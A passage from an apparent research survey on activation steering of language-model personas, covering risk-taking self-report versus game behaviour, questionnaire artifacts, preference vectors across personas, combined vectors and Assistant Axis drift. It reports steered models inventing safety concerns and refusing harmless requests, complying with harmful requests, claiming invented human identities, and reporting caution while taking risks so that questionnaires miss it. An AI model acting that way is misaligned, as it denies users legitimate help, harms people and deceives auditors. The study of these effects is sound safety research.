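In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues added the same steering vector to a model, at the same layers and strength, while it answered a questionnaire and while it played a game. If one internal disposition toward risk controlled both the model's answers and its play, a vector for that disposition should change both. They ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B.

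One game was the Columbia Card Task. The model read how many loss cards there were and how much each kind of card was worth, then gave the number it would turn over. The other was the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon adds money but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and wipes it out. In both games, the researchers took the probabilities of all possible answers and calculated the log odds that the model would go beyond half the maximum. For the card task this is

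log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer).

They collected self-reports with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention risk, and DOSPERT, which lists 30 risky activities such as betting a day's income on a horse race. They converted the Big Five answers into one risk score, using a finding that people who take more risks tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, less agreeable and less conscientious.

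The nine methods of building a vector fall into four groups. Two contrasted instructions for the game, such as "Take maximum risks" and an instruction to be extremely cautious. Two used the model's own choices and no descriptive text. The researchers showed the model many boards of the card game, ranked them by how many cards it would turn over, and contrasted its activations on the high-ranking and low-ranking boards. Three described a risk-taking or cautious person without mentioning the game, and one of these followed the standard persona-vector procedure. The last two used Big Five descriptions that did not mention risk.

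Kocielnik and colleagues measured an effect by running the model once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. They call the difference between the two results the swing. As controls, they did the same with eight random directions per model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector gives log odds of 0.5 when added and −0.3 when subtracted, a swing of 0.8. If the swings of the random directions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect is 8 control standard deviations. In a model where that standard deviation was 0.4, the same swing would be only 2 control standard deviations.

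An effect counted if it went in the intended direction and exceeded the average random swing by more than 3.5 control standard deviations. A test against zero would have been much easier to pass. The researchers averaged each effect over 20 variations of persona, layers and wording, which made the uncertainty of the average so small that a shift of a fraction of a card would have been statistically significant. Scaling by random swings also makes the models easier to compare, since Qwen's responses to the vectors varied ten times as much as Ministral's on the card task.

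### Trait descriptions and choices

The table gives the median effect of each family in control standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the five methods based on trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not change their play in the games more than random vectors would. The effect exceeded the random-direction threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, and in none of the 40 combinations tested on the games. Vectors from the model's own choices exceeded the threshold in all 16 behavioural combinations but barely changed the models' self-reports.

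A weak dose doesn't explain the missing effect on behaviour for four of the five trait-description methods. The researchers raised the dose of these four to eight times the usual value, and the average effect on the games stayed between 0.0 and 1.3. At moderate doses, the only effects large enough to count were the opposite of what was intended, with Qwen turning over fewer cards when steered toward risk. The researchers tested the fifth method, the standard persona vector, only at the usual dose.

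Another objection is that the vectors were recorded at different points. Kocielnik and colleagues recorded activations for most trait descriptions on neutral text, but recorded those for instructions and choices just before the model answered the game. A vector taken from that point might work better there whatever it represents. To check this, they gave the models the same texts as ordinary system prompts, without any vectors. The effects were far larger, but the methods ranked in much the same order. Behaviour made up about 15% of the combined effect for trait descriptions and about half for instructions. Trait descriptions can therefore change behaviour a little when a model reads them, but they change self-report far more.

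Vectors built from the model's own choices had a large effect on the game they came from, but kept only 7% of that effect on the other game. One vector built from the balloon task moved the log odds by 1.63 on that task and by 0.03 on the card task. The generosity vector, by contrast, changed choices in several economic games.

It is also doubtful that these vectors represent an appetite for risk. Whatever a player's attitude to risk, it makes sense to turn over more cards when there are fewer loss cards. Sorting boards by how many cards the model would turn over may therefore partly sort them by safety. A vector built from that contrast could make the model treat a dangerous board as a safe one, but there would be no reason to expect it to work on the balloon task or change how the model describes itself. To isolate an attitude to risk, researchers would need the model to make both bold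 and cautious choices on the same board.

### The shortcut test

Vectors built from instructions for the game were the only ones that often changed both behaviour and self-report. These vectors passed in 11 of 16 behavioural combinations and 24 of 32 self-report combinations. This may not reflect a shared disposition, because one of the instructions also told the model to flip as many cards as possible. A vector built from that instruction could simply push the model toward large numbers, which count as risky in both games.

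To test for such shortcuts, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more vectors from contrasts that contain the surface features without the risk. One contrasts "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. For another, they told the model to choose a large or small number and recorded its activations on questions such as how many copies to print. Others isolate the vocabulary of the games, the format of a rating scale, or agreement with questionnaire items.

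The vector for turning over many cards changed play in the card game by 2.9 in log odds, compared with 1.9 for the "Take maximum risks" vector. The researchers then removed the twelve shortcut directions from each steering vector, using the same arithmetic that removes a sycophancy vector from a warmth vector, and measured how much of the effect remained.

The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (confidence interval 18 to 47%), while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. The 32% depends on the method of averaging over vectors, and another method gives 14%. The instruction vectors' remaining effect on behaviour did not exceed the random-direction threshold at any dose. They kept more of their effect on self-report, around 60%. Once the shortcuts are removed, an instruction to take risks therefore acts much like a trait description, in that it changes what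 the model reports but has no clear effect on what it does.

Some of what the researchers removed may belong to the disposition. In the card game, players take risks by turning over many cards, so a direction for "many cards" overlaps with the behaviour as well as with a verbal cue. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. If so, removing them makes the remaining effect look too small. They also argue that their twelve controls can't cover every shortcut, and that any they missed would make the effect look too large. The experiment can't show which error is bigger. A game in which the risky option has the smaller number would avoid the problem, because a push toward large numbers would then look like caution.

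### Directions at right angles

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those that changed self-report, so adding a vector of one kind hardly changes the model's position along the other.

This is unremarkable by itself, because two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The comparison with vectors that changed the same measure is more informative. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.41 higher than that of vectors that changed different measures. But even a small overlap can matter a great deal. In one of the shortcut tests, removing 5% of an instruction vector's length reduced its effect by 59%.

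To test whether this overlap mattered, Kocielnik and colleagues removed from the behaviour vectors everything they shared with the self-report vectors, and did the reverse for the self-report vectors. The vectors kept 92 to 102% of their effects, so the shared part had accounted for almost none of them.

Separate directions can still depend on the same later processing, as the Skeptic and sycophancy vectors may have done. To test this, the researchers removed directions from the model's activations at every layer, instead of from the vector before adding it. Steering no longer changed self-reports as intended when they removed the twelve shortcut directions, but it still did when they removed twelve random ones. Steering therefore seems to depend on some of the processing that turns an internal state into a rating, even though the vectors don't contain it. However, removing the shortcut directions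 also shifted the unsteered model's answers, so the result may show only that the model had trouble producing ratings.

If separate directions control the two measures, steering should be able to raise one while lowering the other, and Kocielnik and colleagues did this in all four models. Depending on the model, 69 to 89% of attempts made it report more risk-taking while playing more cautiously, or the reverse. Without steering, the two measures disagreed in about 40% of cases. The rates leave out DOSPERT answers from Qwen and OLMo, because the researchers had no vector that reliably raised reported risk-taking there. Including those answers lowers the average from 77% to 71%. The troubling case for auditors is a model that reports caution but takes risks. Someone with access to the model's activations could produce that state, and a questionnaire would not reveal it.

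### What the questionnaires pick up

Even where steering changes a self-report, the change may have little to do with personality. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 56 models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* attributes most of the apparent profiles they found to response bias. A model that tends to agree with any statement will look consistently outgoing on a questionnaire whose items all describe outgoing people. Reversed items reveal this bias, because agreeing with "I am quiet" cancels out agreeing with "I am talkative".

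DOSPERT has no reversed items, so a vector that makes high ratings more likely would raise its risk score without changing the attitudes the ratings are meant to express. The Big Five questionnaire has 16 reversed items, but in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, vectors built only from instructions to produce large quantities still moved its risk score about as much as some of the vectors built from trait descriptions. After the shortcut test, the trait-description vectors kept about two thirds of their effect on self-report, so response habits and wording explain part of the 31 passes out of 40, but probably not most of the effect.

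One Big Five method also builds its vectors from descriptions worded much like the questionnaire items, with words such as "talkative" appearing in both. A vector built this way is almost certain to raise agreement with those items. However, the Big Five vectors moved DOSPERT scores about as much, and DOSPERT shares much less of their vocabulary.

Better questionnaires have not yet closed the gap between self-report and behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers nobody requested. He compared the answers with 151 people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. Self-report correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average, although the human ratings and those of a group of judge models agreed at 0.51.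 Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. On a factor called responsiveness, self-reports matched the judge models' ratings (0.53) much better than the human ones (0.18). This matters for steering studies that support a self-report with a judge model's score, since the two may agree because both come from language models.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares eight open-weight models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they give to value-laden replies to everyday requests. Personas defined by demographic details shifted the questionnaire answers as one would expect from people, but did not shift the reply probabilities.

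*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that models' answers to repeated questionnaires contain stable information specific to each model, though identifying a model works less well across languages. A profile can be stable enough to tell two models apart without predicting much about how either will act.

### How far the result reaches

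Kocielnik and colleagues studied only risk-taking, partly because earlier work had often failed to link what models report about risk with what they do. People show a similar gap. In a large study that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed fairly well, but their behaviour in risk games correlated only weakly with those answers, and only weakly between games. Risk-taking is therefore a hard test for a steering vector, because a consistent disposition is hard to find even in people. Altruism vectors did change gifts of money, so the zero out of 40 may not hold for every trait, although the altruism result lacked a random-direction control.

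The models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues' best result came from a model about thirty times as large, which leaves open whether self-report and behaviour are more closely connected in larger models.

In both games, the "behaviour" was a single decision that the model made by stating in advance a number for what it would do. No cards were turned and no balloon burst, so it never had to decide whether to continue after a loss. The balloon results are weaker still, because the models rarely answered with a bare number. Valid answers received only about 4% of the probability, and the researchers calculated the log odds from that small share. Trait descriptions did not change even these stated choices, but an agent that places real bets over many turns could behave differently from its answers in either the questionnaire or the game.

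## Whether a steered trait holds across prompts, tasks and combinations

Most steering experiments use one kind of prompt, one task and one vector at a time. A coherent character should persist when any or all of these change, at least as well as an unsteered model's usual character does.

### How steady unsteered models are

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, with the questions in 250 random orders. The models always chose the most likely token in this test, so differences between runs came from question order, not random sampling. Order could matter because the models answered one question at a time with their earlier answers still in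 context.

Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. This is modest variation, since a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. The researchers suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, which is a strong conclusion to draw from variation of this size. Smaller models varied more, however, and some remedies increased the variation, including reasoning before answering, even though the models generally became more certain of each answer. Answers to items rewritten to suit language models were no more consistent than answers to the originals.

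A model's answers also varied less when it was asked to play a Buddhist monk and more when it was asked to play a person with schizophrenia. A steering vector might likewise change a model's consistency as well as its average score, but a study that uses only one question order can't detect this. If the vector moves an answer by 0.3 points, reordering the questions could have moved it as much. The baseline covers only self-report, so it doesn't show how much an unsteered model's decisions vary.

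### Detecting a trait and producing it

The Big Five directions that Frising and Balcells found in Llama 3.3 70B work better for detecting traits than for producing them. The researchers tested the directions on adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. Projecting the adjectives onto the directions separated the two groups cleanly, most clearly in the middle and late layers. The directions therefore represent something more general than the fictional characters and questions used to derive them.

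Steering worked less well. The vector that moved the model most reliably from introverted to extraverted statements came from activations averaged over the whole prompt. The vector from the last token did not steer reliably, although last-token directions had separated the adjectives well. As with Yap's risk-taking vector, detecting a trait did not guarantee producing it. The forced-choice test covered only extraversion, and five of its ten statements came from the questionnaire that had produced the trait scores.

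Frising and Balcells found that a character description cancelled their steering, and they suggest this happened because instructions in ordinary language take priority over changes to activations. But their method may have favoured the description, because it spanned many tokens that the model could attend to while generating its answer, while they added the vector at only one token.

The researchers found that open-ended answers hardly changed, but they judged this by reading the outputs, and some of the prompts, such as a request to name the primary colours, give little opportunity to show extraversion. They also point out that a Big Five score averages over different ways of having a trait. One extravert may tell jokes while another organises the group, and the average of the two may not clearly determine how a model should act in a particular situation.

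### One preference vector under six personas

Steering can still work when the prompt describes a character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a vector that changed the model's choices under every persona they tried. They offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and recorded which one it chose. From these choices they calculated a score for how much the model favoured each task, then used regression, as Frising and Balcells had, to find a direction that tracks the score. They call this direction the preference vector.

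The vector came from the model's default persona, the helpful assistant. The six other personas were a mathematician, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, a slacker, a self-aware AI called Aura, and an "evil" persona that enjoys cruelty. To steer a choice between two tasks, the researchers added the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. Across the six personas, the average probability of choosing a task was about 0.05 when the vector was subtracted from that task's activations and 0.95 when it was added. The gap was at least 0.81 for every persona. For the default persona, a random vector of the same size had no effect.

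Moving the evil persona's description to an earlier message made little difference, with probabilities still ranging from 0.10 to 0.90. The contrast with Frising and Balcells's result may come from the models, where the researchers added the vectors, or what the vectors represent. An extraversion vector that pushes toward introversion contradicts a description of an extravert, whereas a preference vector makes one task more attractive without representing what kind of character would prefer it.

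The effect of steering also depended on how much the persona already liked a task. When researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks by adding the vector, the default assistant became only slightly more likely to choose it, presumably because the assistant already valued most harmless tasks highly. The evil persona disliked such tasks, and the same steering raised its probability of choosing the steered one above 0.7.

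These results may not hold for other models. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the regression predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing from steering was 0.06. Doses up to 40 times as high did not help. Gilg and colleagues point out that this model sends each token through only some of its components, which might weaken steering. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yap steered a smaller model with a similar design.

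### Adding a trait or amplifying a character

When Gilg and colleagues applied the vector to open-ended text, its effect depended on the persona. A judge that didn't know which responses were steered rated the evil persona 3.14 for evilness without steering and 4.9 with it. The default persona's rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. In example responses, the contrarian persona also seemed to become more contrarian with steering.

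The vector may represent how good something seems by the standards of whichever character the model is playing. A vector for malice should have made the default assistant more malicious too, but it did not. If the vector instead made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, the evil persona should have moved toward harmful tasks wherever the researchers added the vector, but it chose the harmless task when they added the vector to that one. The projections also support the idea that the standard depends on the persona. Under the default persona, harmless responses scored higher on the preference vector than harmful ones, and under the evil persona the order reversed.

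The evidence that steering amplifies a persona is weaker than the evidence about choices, because steering also suppresses refusals. Without steering, Gemma sometimes refused to play the evil character. In one example, the prompt asked what makes a meaningful life. The unsteered model replied that it was a harmless AI and would not take on a sadistic role, while the steered model's reply described betrayal and screams with relish.

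An average evilness of 3.14 could therefore come from a mix of two kinds of response. If 54% of the responses scored 5 and the rest were refusals scoring 1, the average would be 3.16. Steering could then raise it to 4.9 just by stopping the refusals, without making any response more evil than the worst unsteered ones. The example shows the model refusing the role, although Gilg and colleagues say that these questions contained nothing to refuse. Scoring only the responses that stayed in character would separate the effect of fewer refusals from any increase in how evil the in-character responses are.

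The vector did affect the default assistant in other ways. Doses are scaled so that 1 matches the average length of the activations. At −0.05, the assistant invented safety concerns and refused harmless requests. At 0.05, it expressed strong preferences, turned down work as beneath it, and complied with 65% of harmful requests, compared with none before. It became more assertive and less careful without becoming cruel. A safety test that used only the default persona and evilness ratings would have missed both changes.

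The model doesn't seem to need this direction to choose. Removing it from the activations changed 1 to 2% of choices, fewer than removing a random direction did. The vector can control choices, but the model's preferences must also depend on other directions.

The same design could test whether an ordinary persona vector adds a trait or amplifies the active character. Zhang and colleagues applied their generosity vector with a neutral prompt. If they applied it to a generous persona and a miserly one, both should give more if the vector adds generosity, but the miser should give less if it amplifies the active character.

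### Warmth with and without a character

Even a prompt that names a character without describing its personality may change how strongly a model shows a trait. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) steered one of the 9,216 neurons in a layer of Qwen3.5-4B. They had written a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, such as "Can we meet again soon?", and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds of reply.

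The character was Sam, a 27-year-old texting a friend. Three judge models rated how distant Sam's replies were from 1 to 5. Their averages were between 1.08 and 1.17 without steering and between 2.58 and 2.96 at a dose of 0.3. This dose adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation. Steering three other neurons in the layer at the same dose gave averages between 1.17 and 2.00. A human reader found many pairs of replies equally distant, but where the reader saw a difference, the replies from the chosen neuron were more distant.

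Chawla and Dhiman also gave the model six ordinary assistant tasks without the character prompt. At the same dose, warmth fell only from 3.28 to 3.06, and ratings of the model's task performance barely changed. They conclude that the effect is larger under the character prompt. The comparison is rough, because they report distance with the character prompt and warmth without it. The prompts also differed, since many assistant tasks, unlike a friend's invitation, give the model no obvious chance to be guarded.

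Steering the neuron gave Sam a reserve that had hardly been there before. This is hard to describe as amplifying Sam's personality, since the prompt gave Sam none and the unsteered replies were eager. Steering also affected whether Sam answered questions. Asked for 9 times 6, Sam gave the right answer in all three unsteered replies but in only one of three at a dose of 0.3, and sometimes replied "Who cares about math". Every number Sam gave was correct, so the steered model was still able to answer but more often declined to.

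Chawla and Dhiman also tried four neurons from a public catalogue. One, labelled "Partner", made the model insert words like "partner" without changing how it treated the other person. A test that counted such words would have falsely shown a change in attitude.

### From short questions to emails and summaries

Researchers usually build and tune steering vectors on short, general questions, and the vectors may not work as well on other tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests this for 36 stylistic preferences, including formal tone, sarcasm and emojis, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers built the vectors from answers to questions such as how to improve at public speaking, then applied them while the models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails based on source documents.

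Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models. The researchers suggest that adding a style to summaries is unnatural for the models because summaries are impersonal. Tweet style instead became stronger in both models, perhaps because a summary is already short.

GPT-4.1-mini scored the original answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so some of the apparent loss may reflect a stricter judge or a different rubric. Running both judges on both kinds of text would show how much of the loss comes from the change in scoring.

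The failure of these preferences to transfer shows that a vector can depend on its original task even when the target is as simple as adding headings. Because the preferences are purely stylistic, it doesn't show that a trait like altruism would fail too. Transfer between models is also uneven. Zeng and colleagues steered both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b toward surface traits such as sarcasm and hyperbole, but personality directions that readily steered Qwen3-8B worked poorly on gpt-oss-20b.

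### Several vectors at once

Steering a model toward a character may take several vectors, because a character has more than one trait. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors* compares ways of combining them. One method, orthogonalising, removes the second vector's overlap with the first and then adds both. Another applies each vector at a different layer. A third multiplies each vector by its own dose and averages the results. The "unit norm" method scales every vector to length 1, averages them and applies a single dose.

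The table shows results for steering with two vectors at once, on the original kind of question. The change is the average difference in trait score compared with steering with one vector alone.

| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
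| Average with separate doses | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and only the unit-norm methods kept coherence above the researchers' threshold of 75. One trait also tended to dominate the other. Removing the overlap between vectors did not prevent the loss, but this is a weak test of whether overlap causes it, because the method removed overlap only when both vectors worked best at the same layer.

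When the researchers applied four vectors to the summaries and emails, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested traits. For the unit norm method, part of the reason is that averaging gives each of two vectors half the dose and each of four vectors a quarter. At layer 20 in Qwen, the dose was 58, so each vector had a length of 29 in a pair and 14.5 in a group of four. If the vectors are at right angles, the combined vector also gets shorter, from 41 to 29. Weaker steering would explain why the text became more coherent as the researchers added traits. They suggest raising the dose with the number of vectors, which means tuning it again for each combination.

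*PERSONA* gives a more optimistic account. It builds ten vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each Big Five dimension, and describes them as approximately orthogonal. It then combines them by addition and subtraction. To measure the results, it turns a Big Five questionnaire into practical scenarios and uses a judge model to score the steered model's responses.

Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors gave high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. This is limited evidence that addition works, because the unsteered model already scored 90.8 out of 100 for compassion in a separate test and had little room to improve. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one is a better test, and it kept extraversion high while agreeableness fell. The two vectors could therefore affect the two traits differently at the same time.

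The two studies may disagree partly because they steer toward different kinds of targets. *PERSONA*'s example combines broad traits that can appear in the same sentence, whereas a summary that uses rhyme, slang and screenplay format must meet several constraints on its form. The studies also use different criteria for success. A score can move in the expected direction, as in *PERSONA*, and still be far below the score one vector achieves alone.

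*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* built vectors for pairs of functions, such as exploring possibilities and checking logic, directly from fictional characters who scored high on both. It then tried to reconstruct each combined vector as a weighted sum of the two functions' separate vectors. Across twelve pairs, the matching vectors gave a better reconstruction than unrelated ones, but they still failed to reproduce a substantial part of the combined vector.

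The remainder might represent something found only in the combination, such as a way of being imaginative and critical at once. It might also be noise, because each vector comes from contrasting just ten high-scoring characters with ten low-scoring ones, and ten characters will share other features by chance. The researchers did not test whether the weighted sum and the direct vector produce the same behaviour.

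### Linked traits

Other researchers dispute that personality vectors are independent. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues report that Big Five directions are "neither orthogonal nor independent", and that agreeableness and openness are one of the linked pairs. *PERSONA* also reports that its vectors for nervousness and carelessness point in partly the same direction, which it attributes to texts in which anxious people are distracted or clumsy. It argues that such links have predictable effects and do not undermine the vector algebra.

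How researchers calculate trait vectors can affect whether the vectors look linked. Suppose a model records agreeableness only in the first entry of its activations and openness only in the second, and that agreeable characters in the examples also tend to be open. Characters with high and low agreeableness differ on average by 4 in the first entry and 2 in the second, while those with high and low openness differ by 2 and 4. The difference-in-means vectors are therefore (4, 2) and (2, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A regression that predicts agreeableness needs only the first entry, so it gives (1, 0). The regression for openness gives (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.

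This may be one reason Frising and Balcells, who used regression, found nearly perpendicular directions. In the invented case, the link between agreeableness and openness comes from the examples. A difference-in-means vector for agreeableness would raise openness as a side effect, and most people would call that vector contaminated.

But a link between traits can also be part of a character. A nervous person may make more mistakes, and a model that has learned this from human writing might portray nervousness that way however researchers build the vector. Requiring each trait to change alone could then make the character less believable. Vectors at right angles can also have overlapping effects, as Yap's agency axis suggests, so independent vectors don't prove that a character is well organised.

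When Bhandari and colleagues forced the directions to be fully orthogonal, steering became much less effective. They argue that the shared parts keep the activations within the model's natural range. If so, the overlap helps steering without necessarily being part of a personality. It could represent a general move away from the neutral assistant's voice, which would fit Izawa and colleagues' finding that the same few attention heads carry several unrelated personas. Removing such a component would weaken every trait, even if the traits were unrelated.

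To separate these explanations, researchers could rebuild the nervousness vector from several unrelated sets of text and give the steered model a task with countable errors, such as copying numbers into a table. If the model made more mistakes with every version of the vector than it did unsteered or with random vectors that left the text equally coherent, nervousness and carelessness would be linked in its behaviour. If its writing became hesitant and scattered but the numbers were still right, the overlap would be mostly stylistic.

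## Persona drift in conversation and attempts to hold a persona in place

A trait that holds across prompts and tasks may still not last through a long conversation. An unsteered model may drift from its default persona in response to what the user writes, and a persona set by a prompt or a vector may fade as the text gets longer. Steering itself can also damage a conversation. Researchers have studied unsteered models much more than steered ones, and much of their evidence relies on a map of where the default persona sits among other characters.

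### The assistant among 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues made this map in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compiled 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 responses for each role. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers averaged the activations over the accepted responses to get a vector for each role, and Kelkar and colleagues later used these vectors against sycophancy. To get the average for the default assistant, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues asked the same questions with a neutral system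 prompt or none.

The researchers next used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at one end of this direction but closer to the middle of the others.

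Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

axis = mean(default assistant) − mean(fully played roles).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default assistant's average activations are (5, 6) and three roles have vectors of (1, 4), (3, 2) and (2, 0). The roles average (2, 2), and subtracting this from the assistant's average gives the axis, (3, 4). Dividing the axis by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The default assistant's projection on v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, while the average role's is 2.8. Averaging the roles removes most of the differences between them, so the projection measures how far a response is from the assistant but not which character has replaced it.

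All the persona directions together accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

Part of the axis seems to come from the text a model learns from before it is trained as an assistant. The first direction in the base version of Gemma, which has no chat training, had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the one in the chat version. But the base model was processing responses written by the chat model, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text. Steering provides separate evidence. When the researchers steered base models toward the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the models more often described supportive or professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and less often described a religious purpose.

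### What moves an unsteered model

To find out what causes drift, Lu and colleagues had a second language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four settings: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and philosophical discussion about AI. They repeated the experiment with two other models as the user. Coding conversations stayed within the assistant's usual range, and writing conversations mostly did too, though Gemma drifted in some of them. The projection fell much further in the therapy and philosophy conversations, in all three models tested and with all three simulated users.

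The projection stayed high when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions. It was low after users disclosed something painful, asked for a particular literary voice, demanded that the model describe its experiences, or accused it of hiding behind its training.

The researchers also found that the meaning of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the model's next reply on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The position therefore depends mainly on what the user has just written. If a user's messages become more emotional over an hour, the position will fall even if the model has no tendency to drift on its own.

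One of their examples shows the effect in reverse. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection dropped. Several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, brought the projection back into the normal range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. A few questions about investing would not normally reverse a gradual loss of character.

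A model far from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful answers, but distance alone doesn't determine its behavior. Lu and colleagues put models into each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asked harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered them, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

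### After a long coding session

Coding may be less stabilising in sessions much longer than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly software work, from users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user messages. At various points in a session, they copied the text so far, gave it to a model, and asked an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" They discarded the copy after each question so that earlier questions could not influence later ones. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge rated how much each reply sounded like the trained assistant, from 0 to 3.

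After text from one representative coding session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler. The models came from ten organisations and included commercial ones, since this test doesn't need access to activations. A model might say it has no preferences after filler, but choose Python and give reasons after the coding session.

The shift was often present at the first point measured and did not generally grow as the session got longer. Text from unrelated sessions caused a similar shift. As in Lu and colleagues' conversations, the content of the context seems to matter more than how long the session has run.

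It is debatable whether preferring Python is a change of character. Under the rating, denying any preference counts as the assistant's proper behaviour, and Ding and colleagues say only that the "response register" changes, without claiming that an underlying persona does. Some effects went beyond tone. In chat without tools, the same session text made models write longer replies and break instructions about output format, such as an instruction to give a single command with no introduction.

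The study doesn't directly contradict Lu and colleagues' findings, because Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding itself, while Ding and colleagues scored answers to personal questions afterwards. A model could stay close to its usual position while fixing a bug and still answer a question about its tastes differently than it would in a new chat.

### Steering away from the assistant

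Lu and colleagues also steered models along the axis. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the unsteered models usually played while still identifying as an AI. They then asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" at different steering strengths.

Steering the models slightly away from the assistant persona made them take on roles more fully. When asked its name while playing a debugger, unsteered Qwen answered that it was Qwen, a language model, while steered Qwen answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. A steered model playing an economist claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen most often invented human lives, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally.

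The system prompt supplied the profession, and the model invented the biography once steering had weakened its usual claim to be an AI. Details such as Alex Carter and São Paulo weren't in the vector. Gilg and colleagues saw something similar when their preference vector strengthened whichever persona the prompt described. The questions are only about who the model is, so the answers show a change in self-report. Giving the model faulty code would better test whether it had become more of a debugger.

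At higher doses, Gemma and Llama shifted to a mystical, theatrical voice, and Qwen sometimes did too. In the role of a planner, a model called itself Ka'zion, and in the role of a debugger, one prayed "to the god of the code". Very different professions sounded alike, which suggests that a shared style had replaced the individual roles.

This may happen because subtracting the average of 275 characters from the assistant leaves what most role-playing has in common rather than a particular character. That common part probably includes vivid, dramatic language, so steering strongly away from the assistant would make the language more dramatic without adding any goals or values. However, base models also became less likely to describe a religious purpose when steered toward the assistant, so the link with mysticism may have existed before the model learned to act as an assistant.

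### A floor under the projection

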